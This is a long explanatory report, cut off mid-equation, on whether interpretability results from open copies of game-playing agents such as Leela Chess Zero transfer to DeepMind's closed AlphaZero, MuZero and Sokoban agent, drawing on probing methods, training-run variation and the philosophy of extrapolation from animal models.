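# Do interpretability findings on open copies of game-playing agents hold for the closed originals?

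## The closed systems, their open copies and the tools used to study them

Interpretability research studies which quantities a trained neural network's internal activity encodes and which of these affect its output. Game-playing agents are convenient subjects because the rules are exact, strength is easy to measure, and chess players already know what good reasoning about a position looks like. Three of the best-known agents come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess); MuZero, which plays the same games and Atari video games; and a recurrent network that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. DeepMind described all three in papers but never released the trained networks. Outside researchers therefore study open systems that follow the published methods, and it is unclear how much of what they find also holds for DeepMind's own agents.

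The clearest case is Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported that in some tactical positions Leela's network represents the move it would play after the opponent's reply, and uses this to choose its current move. It does so in a single pass, without trying out any variations. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, which is a reason to expect its network to do the same. But the Leela network they studied is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, while AlphaZero's is convolutional, the type common in image recognition. Nobody outside DeepMind can run the same experiments on AlphaZero to check.

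In this report, an *original* is a closed system whose trained weights (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes) are not public. A *reproduction* is an openly available system built to follow an original's published method, whether or not it copies the architecture. *Look-ahead* means that a network internally uses information about future moves on one line of play. *Search* also requires comparing several lines.

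### How AlphaZero works

The fullest description comes from Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which appeared in *Science* in December 2018. At the core is a neural network with weights $\theta$ that takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and $v$ is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Most of the network is a shared body. Two small output parts, the policy head and the value head, turn the body's final activations into $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$.

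During a game, the agent chooses its moves using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which calls the network many times. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through a tree of continuations. At every step it favours moves with few visits, a high probability from the policy head and good values in earlier simulations. The network evaluates the position at the end of the path, and that value is added to the averages for the moves along it. After all the simulations, the visit counts for the moves from the current position give a new distribution, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is normally better than the policy head's original distribution.

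AlphaZero learns by playing itself, starting from random weights and knowing only the rules. Each finished game has an outcome $z$ of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value head to predict the real outcome, the second trains the policy head to match the move distribution that the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small. The second term matters most here because it trains the network to produce immediately what the search needed many simulations to find. A network trained this way might well develop some look-ahead of its own, though the formula does not guarantee it.

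The chess version took about nine hours to train, over 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips generating the games. Leela's developers had no such cluster, so they spread the work over volunteers' computers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* entry, these computers download the latest network, have it play against itself and upload the results to a server, which periodically issues new weights.

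### MuZero and the Sokoban agent

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game, because it has to know which position follows each move. MuZero learns a substitute. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, split the network into three functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

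The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far (board positions or screen images) into a hidden state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function $f$ outputs a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's two heads. The tree search runs over hidden states instead of real positions.

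In training, MuZero unrolls this model for five hypothetical steps and compares its predictions with what happened. The loss adds up errors in policy, value and reward over those steps:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) \right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $K = 5$ and $u$ is the reward that the game really gave. (In board games the reward term drops out, since only the final result counts.) No term asks the hidden state to match the true board, or even to hold enough information to redraw it. MuZero still equalled AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. What its hidden states contain is therefore something to find out by experiment, and the design alone does not tell.

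The third original plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper must push boxes onto marked squares. The keeper can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Planning is worthwhile because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. DeepMind's agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a layer that processes a grid, as an image-recognition network does, and also carries memory from one moment to the next. DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and applies each of them three times before every move. The agent learned by trial and error, with no tree search and no built-in or separately trained model of the game, so any planning it does has to take place in the network's activations.

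### The network and the full system

The name "AlphaZero" refers to both a network and the program that uses it in a search, and confusing the two can invalidate an argument about look-ahead. The full program looks ahead by design because it runs MCTS. Whether the network looks ahead on its own is an open question, and most interpretability studies examine only the network.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had access to AlphaZero's internals and studied its network without the search. They used the policy head's raw probabilities and warn that the top-ranked move may not be the one AlphaZero plays with search switched on. Jenner and colleagues also studied Leela's network without search, and their paper uses "Leela" to mean the network unless stated otherwise. Even without search, that network reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess,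 an online chess site, using one pass per move.

How much search improves on the network's own play depends on the game. The supplement to MuZero's journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, compares a network that plays its first choice of move with the same network using search. Search gave a clear advantage throughout training in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, but the gain from longer searches was much larger in Go. A finding about the network alone therefore accounts for more of the full agent's behavior in some games than in others.

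DeepMind's published AlphaZero games come from the full program, which searched about 60,000 positions per second under time controls of three hours a game. The interpretability findings on Leela concern the network alone, which evaluates a single position. An outsider who compares these games with those findings is therefore comparing a network with search to a network without it, and a brilliant sacrifice in a published game could owe as much to the search as to the network.

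The Sokoban agent does not have this problem because the network is the whole agent. MuZero is an intermediate case, because its search is an ordinary procedure outside the network but the network produces the hidden states that the search uses. Anyone studying the dynamics function is therefore studying part of the search.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. McGrath and colleagues took chess concepts that a short program can compute, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For a numerical concept $c$ and the activations $x_d$ after layer $d$, they fitted a linear function

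$$g_w(x_d) = w^{\top}[x_d, 1]$$

with weights $w$ that minimise the squared error against $c$, plus a penalty that favours small and sparse weights. They fitted each numerical probe on 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others. A good score means little without a comparison, since the concept might be just as easy to read from the raw board, so they also probed the input and a network with random weights. Even a probe that passes these checks shows only a correlation. The network may carry the information and never use it.

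*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. Jenner and colleagues took a chess puzzle and made a second version with one small change, such as an added or missing piece, that altered Leela's preferred move. They ran the network on both versions, then reran it on the original puzzle with the activations at a single square and layer replaced by those from the altered version. If the probability of the correct move drops sharply, the original activations held information that the network needed. The result depends heavily on the change chosen, so they kept changes that strongly affected Leela but barely affected a weaker network, to pick out something more demanding than simple pattern recognition.

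In *ablation*, a blunter method, the researcher removes a component, often by setting its values to zero, and measures how much worse the system performs. The component's values may seldom be zero in normal running, so the drop can reflect general disruption rather than the loss of that component's function. Researchers usually guard against this by removing comparable parts elsewhere and checking that little changes. Jenner and colleagues did this when they cut connections between squares inside Leela.

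Probing, patching and ablation all require access to the network's weights, either directly or through a colleague who has them. A probe needs activations from tens of thousands of positions. Patching and ablation require more access, because the experimenter must intervene in the network while it runs. Researchers can't use any of these methods with game records alone, however many they have.

### What DeepMind has released

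The first public account of AlphaZero was a 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, which described the method and the loss. A year later, the *Science* paper added pseudocode and changed some details, including the number of second-generation chips that trained the networks (16 instead of 64). Leela began playing in tournaments in April 2018, before the pseudocode came out, so its developers built their first versions without it.

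DeepMind's announcement page, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), offers downloads of papers, artwork and the records of 210 chess games against the engine Stockfish and 100 shogi games against the engine Elmo. It lists no code or weights. The chess games are a sample; ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) pointed out that the paper gives results for 1,000.

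McGrath and colleagues released somewhat more in 2022. They deposited move trees, which lay out lines of play branch by branch, and "factorized" representation data, which break the network's activations down into a smaller set of recurring patterns. Outsiders can browse those patterns but cannot train a new probe on the full activations or do any patching. McGrath and colleagues wrote that sharing the algorithm's code, the network weights or the generated representation data would be "technically infeasible at present", but did not explain why. Size is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since Leela's developers distribute similar networks as ordinary downloads. No later public release of the weights is known.

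OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source library of games and learning algorithms, includes an AlphaZero implementation that anyone can run. Its documentation page, *AlphaZero*, opens with a disclaimer that this is a re-implementation for illustration, separate from the code behind the published results. It can handle games like Connect Four, but its developers did not design it to reach superhuman strength in chess or Go. The program trains a new network from scratch, so users do not get the original AlphaZero network. The shared name has caused some confusion. In January 2021, Birchfield posted about the code on a computer chess forum, in a thread titled *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*. Her post correctly called it a reimplementation, but the title did not, and someone soon replied asking for Windows builds to test.

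The journal version of the MuZero paper comes with pseudocode and the data behind its figures, but no trained network. Others have turned the pseudocode into working programs. One public code directory, which shares the paper's title, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, provides environments for tic-tac-toe and Atari. DeepMind published a paper on the Sokoban agent and a large set of puzzle levels, but not the trained weights. Researchers who want to study the internals of such an agent have to train one themselves.

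Leela is far more open. Its code is under a free-software licence and its training data is under an open database licence. The weights are on the project's website, but Jenner and colleagues could not find a licence for them.

| Original | Public material from DeepMind | Open reproductions | Studies of the original's internals | Studies of reproductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Papers, pseudocode, 210 chess and 100 shogi games, move trees, factorised activations | Leela Chess Zero (code, data and weights); OpenSpiel's version (code, for smaller games) | McGrath and colleagues, on the network without search | Jenner and colleagues, on Leela's network without search |
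| MuZero | Papers, pseudocode, data behind the figures | Several independent implementations | Schrittwieser and colleagues, on performance with more or less search | Researchers outside DeepMind, on learned models they trained themselves |
| Sokoban agent (DRC) | Paper, puzzle levels | Retrained DRC networks | No study with public weights | Researchers outside DeepMind, on retrained networks |

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero afresh rather than examining the network that beat Stockfish in 2018. They trained it several times from different random starting points, for a million steps instead of 700,000. Their study had the best access to AlphaZero, but applying its findings to the 2018 network still requires a small inference from one training run to another.

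## Which kinds of claim can be carried from a copy to an original

Researchers who find a property P, such as look-ahead, in a reproduction's network might make any of five claims. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Name | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some network trained this way has P | One well-established case |
| Frequency | Networks trained this way usually have P | Several separate training runs |
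| Transfer | The original has P | Evidence of frequency, plus grounds for treating the original as the same kind of network |
| Mechanism | The original produces P by the same algorithm | An account of the copy's algorithm, plus grounds for ruling out other algorithms in the original |
| Location | The original does this in the same layers, heads or channels | Direct inspection of the original |

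A single reproduction can prove only the existence claim. It gives some support to the others, but less to those further down the table. The table orders the claims by difficulty, but a harder claim does not always imply the easier ones. For example, AlphaZero could have look-ahead even if most networks trained like it do not.

### Existence and frequency

Jenner and colleagues rightly call their result on Leela an "existence proof". Existence claims can hold even when the evidence is heavily selected. The team began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Finding look-ahead in that 2.5% is enough to show that a network can learn it. The team leaves open how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

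Whether an existence claim has been proven also depends on how broadly it defines the class of networks. Leela proves that some neural network trained to play chess has learned look-ahead, but it does not prove this for AlphaZero's narrower class, convolutional networks trained by self-play.

A claim about how often something occurs across trained networks needs evidence from several separate training runs, because a single network may be atypical. Two snapshots from the same run share most of their history, so they provide little more evidence than one.

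### Mechanism and location

Two systems can do the same job in different ways. Birds push air through their lungs in one direction with a series of air sacs, while mammals draw it in and out with a diaphragm, and both fully oxygenate their blood. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, LaFollette and Shanks (1995) use this example against researchers who infer from an organ's function in an animal that the human organ works by the same causes, a mistake they call the "modeller's functional fallacy". The same mistake is possible with networks. Even if both Leela and AlphaZero turned out to represent a future move, they could compute or use it differently.

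There is not yet a complete account of the look-ahead mechanism to carry over to the original. Jenner and colleagues identified some of the components involved but say they do not know the exact algorithm.

Claims about location are weaker still, because the numbering of a network's parts is mostly arbitrary. Take two successive layers that compute $V\sigma(Wx)$, where $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ acts on each channel separately. Now shuffle the channels with a permutation matrix $\Pi$ and shuffle the next layer's weights to match:

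$$(V\Pi^{\top})\,\sigma(\Pi W x) = V\sigma(Wx)$$

Reordering the channels in a layer, along with the weights that connect to them, doesn't change the network's output. A layer with $n$ channels has $n!$ equivalent orderings, and which one a training run produces depends on chance. A claim like "channel 17 detects forks" therefore has no meaning outside the network in which it was found. The same is true of the numbering within a layer of attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions. Layers do have a real order, so a claim about rough depth, such as "in the middle of the network", is more likely to carry over from a copy to the original.

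Even the layer where a component forms can vary between training runs of the same model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, looking for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment. These heads formed at almost the same point in training in every run, but in the smallest models they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run.

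Trott distinguishes five ways parts of two networks can correspond: in function, position, time of development, relations to other parts, and geometry. He treats function as the minimum for saying that two networks have the same circuit, and the others as reasons for more confidence. Jenner and colleagues traced part of Leela's look-ahead to head 12 in layer 12, which often carries information from the square of a later move to the square of the immediate one. AlphaZero's convolutional network has no attention heads, so nothing in it could match that head by position, though some component might do the same job.

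### How much a few runs can show

A small calculation shows how quickly evidence about frequency builds up and where it stops helping. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ training runs show P. Assume that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they differ only in their random starting points. Let $\theta$ be the unknown share of such runs that have P, and treat every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The probability that the next run has P is then

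$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. If two out of two runs show P, the probability that the next run shows it is 0.75. If ten out of ten do, the probability is about 0.92. The choice of prior matters when there are so few runs. The Beta(½, ½) prior, which puts more weight on values of $\theta$ near 0 and 1, raises the probability for two out of two to 0.83.

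The original is not simply the next run. Its network may have a different architecture, its developers may have trained it for longer, and some details of the training may never have appeared in print. Let $w$ be the probability that, as far as P is concerned, the original belongs to the same population as the copies. If it does not, let it have P with some base rate $b$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{original has P}) = w\,\frac{k+1}{n+2} + (1-w)\,b$$

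With $w = 0.5$, $b = 0.2$ and two runs out of two, this comes to $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.475$. Both $w$ and $b$ are assumed values, not estimates for AlphaZero or any other agent.

| Copies that show P | Next run of the copy | Original, $w=0.9$ | Original, $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited, all with P | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

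The last column rises slowly and can never pass 0.60. More runs of the same copy make the frequency claim more certain but provide no information about $w$. Going from two runs to ten adds only about 0.08, while raising $b$ from 0.2 to 0.6 with two runs adds 0.20. Researchers could justify a higher $b$ by finding P in networks with quite different designs. For an outsider with a fixed budget, a few varied copies may therefore be more useful than many runs of one copy.

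The value of $w$ also depends on the property. The difference between a transformer and a convolutional network might hardly matter for whether a network tracks which player has more pieces, but it could matter a great deal for how information travels from one side of the board to the other. A single figure for how similar Leela is to AlphaZero would hide these differences.

### The extrapolator's circle

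Most of the difficulty is therefore in justifying a value for $w$. The obvious way, showing that the copy and the original work alike in the relevant respects, requires already knowing much of what one hoped to learn from the copy.

Philosophers of science know this problem from animal experiments, which LaFollette and Shanks analyze as arguments by analogy. An animal shares some properties with humans and also has a further property, so humans probably have it too. For this to work, they say, the shared properties must be causal, they must be causally connected to the further property, and there must be no causally relevant differences between animal and human. Only tests on humans can establish the last condition, but researchers use animals to avoid those tests. Daniel Steel named this the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

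Small differences between two systems can make it wrong to infer one's mechanism from the other's. The body gets rid of phenol, a toxic compound, mainly by attaching either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Pigs use glucuronic acid for about 95% of the phenol, whereas humans use it for 12% and sulphate for 80%. Even closely related species can differ. LaFollette and Shanks report that tests for cancer-causing chemicals gave the same result in rats and mice for only 70% of the substances. Species with a common ancestor can therefore have different mechanisms, and so may two game-playing agents built from the same research paper.

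In *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter of their book *Brute Science* (1996), LaFollette and Shanks add that two systems can differ in how their parts interact as well as in the parts themselves. They argue that nobody knows beforehand which animal findings will fail in humans, without claiming that all of them will.

LaFollette and Shanks argue that a good track record gets around the circle only if the cases tried so far are typical of the rest. Even if rats and humans had responded alike to 80% of the chemicals tried, we couldn't assume 80% agreement on the next, because most of those tried might belong to one chemical family. Likewise, agreement between AlphaZero and its copies on simple chess concepts is weak evidence that they agree on look-ahead, because the two kinds of property may arise for different reasons.

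Agreement on positive results can also mislead. In one set of tests, rats developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that were probably harmless to humans. An animal that develops cancer from nearly everything will also develop it from every known human carcinogen, but it is still a poor guide to which substances are dangerous to humans. To judge a copy, researchers would also need to test whether it lacks properties that the original is known to lack.

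LaFollette and Shanks still see a use for animal models as sources of hypotheses. A finding in a reproduction is useful in the same way even if $w$ is low, because anyone who has AlphaZero's weights can use it to decide what to test first.

### Steel's reply, and whether it works for a closed network

Steel's answer to the circle is *comparative process tracing*. The researcher works out the chain of causes in the model, then compares model and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. A late stage through which every effect must pass is especially useful, because if the two match there, earlier differences have not blocked the effect, and the researcher doesn't need to trace the whole chain in the target.

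Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so scientists needed to know which animal humans resemble. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, recounts that the early steps of metabolism were similar in all three species. At a later step, mice detoxified the substance very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Cultured human cells also showed the kind of mutation found in the rats. The rat was therefore the better model, and scientists could establish this without giving aflatoxin to people.

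The method still requires some evidence about the target's mechanism. Khosrowi (2019) stresses this in *Extrapolation of causal effects* and notes that the aflatoxin researchers had human cells to experiment on. The equivalent for a closed network would be a sample of its activations. DeepMind has published such evidence for some chess concepts in AlphaZero, so these can be compared at selected stages. It has published no comparable test for look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues point out that the earlier studies of AlphaZero's internals did not specifically examine look-ahead.

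AlphaZero's network affects play only through its policy and value outputs, so these are a natural late stage at which to compare a copy with the original. But the published games do not reveal these outputs, because the tree search comes between them and the moves.

The aflatoxin case had a similar complication, because many of the people exposed to the poison also carried hepatitis B, which itself causes liver cancer. Epidemiologists could separate the two causes because exposure and infection varied from person to person. AlphaZero's published games have no such variation, since all of them were played with search. Khosrowi describes the same obstacle in public policy. Before anyone has handed out bed nets in a region, researchers cannot tell from its data whether people there will hang the nets up or fish with them. To begin separating the network's contribution from the search's, researchers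 would need games or move probabilities from AlphaZero with search switched off.

Even if a copy's outputs matched the original's perfectly, the two could use different mechanisms. Russo (2009) makes this objection to Steel's theory in *Comparative process tracing*. Steel's central theorem lets a researcher conclude that a cause which operates in the model also has some effect in the target, provided that nothing in the target blocks its path. But different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of effects, so this conclusion does not identify the mechanism. For game-playing agents, the method could at best support the claim that a cause found in the copy also has some effect in the original. It would not establish that the two networks use the same algorithm.

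Researchers without access to the original can retrain a copy with one feature changed, whereas toxicologists can't rerun evolution that way. If Leela differs from AlphaZero in architecture, a researcher can train one network of each type on the same data and check whether both have the property in question. LaFollette and Shanks note that partial similarity is enough when the shared parts work independently of the parts that differ, and this experiment tests that independence directly. Trott expects progress on generalisation in language models to come from similar work that maps design features to the mechanisms they produce.

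Retraining is probably the best way for outsiders to raise $w$, because it doesn't require access to the original. But they can't vary details that DeepMind never disclosed, and a copy trained on a small budget may lack properties that appear only with more training.

### Why "not found" carries over less well than "found"

Researchers who find P in one network have settled the existence claim, but a failed search does not show that even the network they searched lacks P. The information could be in a form their probe cannot read, or the network might use it only in positions they did not test.

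Jenner and colleagues tested Leela for look-ahead only on puzzles it solved, because for those they knew which future moves to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it might still be looking ahead along some other line, but they say this would be hard to demonstrate without knowing the line. They also did not test whether Leela compares several lines. It is therefore accurate to say that no one has shown that Leela searches, but their evidence does not establish that it doesn't.

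Some assumed numbers make the asymmetry clearer. Let P have an even chance of being present in a network. Suppose that a method detects it half the time when it is there and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is not. A positive result raises the probability of P from 0.50 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.91$$

A negative result lowers it only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.34$$

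If a method detects P 95% of the time, a negative result would bring the probability down to 0.05. Claims that a property is absent can therefore be well founded, but researchers first have to show that their method would have found the property, for example by running it on a network known to have P.

Concluding that the original lacks a property because the copy lacks it carries a further risk. Copies are often smaller than the original or trained for less time, and some properties appear late in training. The attention heads that Trott studied emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, so someone who examined the same models earlier in training would have found none. The heads were also more pronounced in the larger models.

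This reasoning is reversed when the copy is stronger than the original. Jenner and colleagues describe Leela as much stronger than AlphaZero, so AlphaZero may lack an ability that Leela has. If even Leela lacked an ability, that would be better evidence than usual that AlphaZero lacks it too, provided the method used to look for it was sensitive enough.

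## How much separate training runs of one system differ

If DeepMind trained AlphaZero again with the same code but a new random starting point, or *seed*, it would get a different network. We can't expect an outsider's copy to match the 2018 AlphaZero more closely than this second network would. A mismatch between the copy and the original is therefore evidence of a difference in design or training only if it is larger than the variation between the original's own training runs.

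For a property with a numerical value, such as how many pawns a network thinks a knight is worth, the yardstick takes a line of algebra. Suppose that the original's runs vary around a mean $\mu_O$ with variance $\sigma_O^2$, and the copy's runs around $\mu_C$ with variance $\sigma_C^2$. The expected squared difference between one run of each is

$$(\mu_O - \mu_C)^2 + \sigma_O^2 + \sigma_C^2$$

while between two runs of the original it is $2\sigma_O^2$. If the copy's runs vary as much as the original's, the two figures differ only by $(\mu_O - \mu_C)^2$, which is the part that the change of recipe explains. Estimating it takes several runs on both sides. Outsiders can train as many copies as they can afford, but only DeepMind can rerun AlphaZero exactly.

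### DeepMind's repeat runs of AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues repeated their concept probes on a second AlphaZero run and reported "remarkable consistency" in how the concepts developed. They trained new probes for each network, so the agreement means that both networks hold the information in a readable form, but not necessarily in the same neurons. They probed well over 100 concepts, but all in the same two networks, so the evidence is weaker than the number of concepts makes it look.

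They used three runs to study the value head. For each network they fitted a simple formula that predicts the value head's output $v$ from the difference in piece counts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w^{\top}[d_{\text{pawn}}, d_{\text{knight}}, d_{\text{bishop}}, d_{\text{rook}}, d_{\text{queen}}, 1]\right)$$

Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. Averaged over the three runs, these values approached those in chess textbooks after about 128,000 training steps. The runs also ended with a similar spread of first moves for White. After a million steps, the three policy heads had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 moves. An even choice among all 20 legal first moves would have an entropy of $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits.

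The runs differed much more on some moves. The Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which attacks White's bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which brings out a knight. Many experts now consider them equally good. McGrath and colleagues give the policy head's probabilities in four runs, again after a million steps; the last column here is 100% minus the total for the three listed moves.

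| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 | 3...Bc5 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

A standard measure of the gap between two such rows is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one row into the other. Between runs 1 and 2 it is 87.4 percentage points, and between runs 2 and 3 it is 3.9. Of the six possible pairs, two are less than 4 points apart and the other four are between 81 and 88. (The true distances could be about five points higher, because the last column lumps many moves together.)

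A copy of AlphaZero could differ from the original by 85 points in this position and still be as close as most pairs of AlphaZero runs are to each other. The average distance between runs, about 58 points, is misleading because no pair is close to it. A copy that gave each main reply a probability of 47.5% would be only 40 to 46 points from every run, less than the average, but it would behave like none of them. When runs fall into two groups, a researcher should check whether the copy belongs to one of them rather than compare its distance with the average.

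Two of the four runs in the table preferred the Berlin, so Laplace's rule gives a fifth run a probability of $(2+1)/(4+2) = 0.5$ of preferring it. Even a perfect copy of the recipe would therefore predict the choice of the network that beat Stockfish in 2018 no better than chance.

McGrath and colleagues found many positions where move preferences differed between training runs and described this one in detail, so the 87-point gap may not be typical. The probabilities come from the policy head without search, but search would have little effect on a choice between two moves of nearly equal value.

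The broad features of AlphaZero's chess knowledge were stable across these runs, but some of its specific choices varied. Networks that represent the board in the same way could still favour different moves because of small differences in the policy head's final weights.

### Why training leaves some things to chance

AlphaZero's training method may explain why each network so strongly favours one move when the alternatives are about equally good, though this is a conjecture. The search favours moves with a high probability from the policy head, and the policy head learns to imitate the search, so a small early lead for one of two equally good moves can grow with each round. The preferred line then appears in more of the games from which the network learns. McGrath and colleagues did observe that the preference formed quickly and early in training.

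D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, address the wider problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that perform equally well on the usual test but differ in other ways. In symbols, let $L^*$ be the lowest loss that training can reach, and consider all the networks that come within a small margin of it:

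$$\Theta_\varepsilon = \{\theta : L(\theta) \leq L^* + \varepsilon\}$$

A task determines a property of the networks trained on it only if all the successful networks that training is likely to find share that property. Chess largely determines how a network values a queen, because a network that gets this wrong will lose games, but it doesn't determine which of two sound defences the network chooses.

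The training loss depends on a network's outputs, so it constrains the network's internal computations only indirectly. Equal playing strength is therefore weak evidence that a copy works like the original internally. A rating summarizes thousands of decisions in one number, and networks can have the same rating but differ in their openings, mistakes and internal computations.

It's unclear whether all strong training runs learn look-ahead, as they do the value of a queen, or whether it varies between runs, like the choice of defence. If a network cannot find certain tactical moves in one pass without representing later moves, every strong run should learn to represent them. If it can find those moves equally well by recognising patterns, some runs may learn look-ahead and others may not. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing several separately trained Leela networks,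 but not by studying only one.

### The universality hypothesis

Many interpretability researchers hope that chance in training has little effect on what a network learns internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim known as the *universality hypothesis*. They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them.

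Their evidence came from image recognition, where they found neurons that respond to curved lines in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They nevertheless called universality and their two other main claims "deliberately speculative". They compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. In the strong form, similarly trained networks all develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, they follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. If the strong form holds, a mechanism found in one copy probably exists in the original too. The weak form would support claims about what kind of thing the original computes, but not about its particular circuits.

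### Early tests on arithmetic

The first detailed tests used networks small enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to take two elements of a mathematical group, $a$ and $b$, and output their combination $ab$. One of their groups consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, which always gives another of the 120.

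The networks they examined converted each element into a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiplied the matrices and scored every possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For addition modulo $n$, which works like adding hours on a clock with $n$ hours, it becomes

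$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

When $n$ is prime, any whole-number frequency $k$ from 1 to $(n-1)/2$ gives the right answer. For $n = 113$, there are 56 such frequencies and about 3.8 million possible sets of five. The networks all used the same general algorithm, but which matrices they learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality held but strong universality did not.

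In the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that even the general algorithm could vary. They studied modular addition, in which each number becomes a point on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$ for some frequency $f$. In the Clock algorithm the network adds the two angles:

$$[\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)]$$

In the Pizza algorithm it adds the coordinates of the two points instead:

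$$[\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b]$$

Networks switched abruptly between two ways of doing the same task as the researchers changed the networks' width or the strength of their attention. This became a standard counterexample to universality, and it was worrying for anyone studying copies because the networks had similar designs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute it. Earlier work had found that neurons in the first layer after attention compute roughly $\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$, where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that each neuron learns. If the two shifts are equal, the formula expands to

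$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

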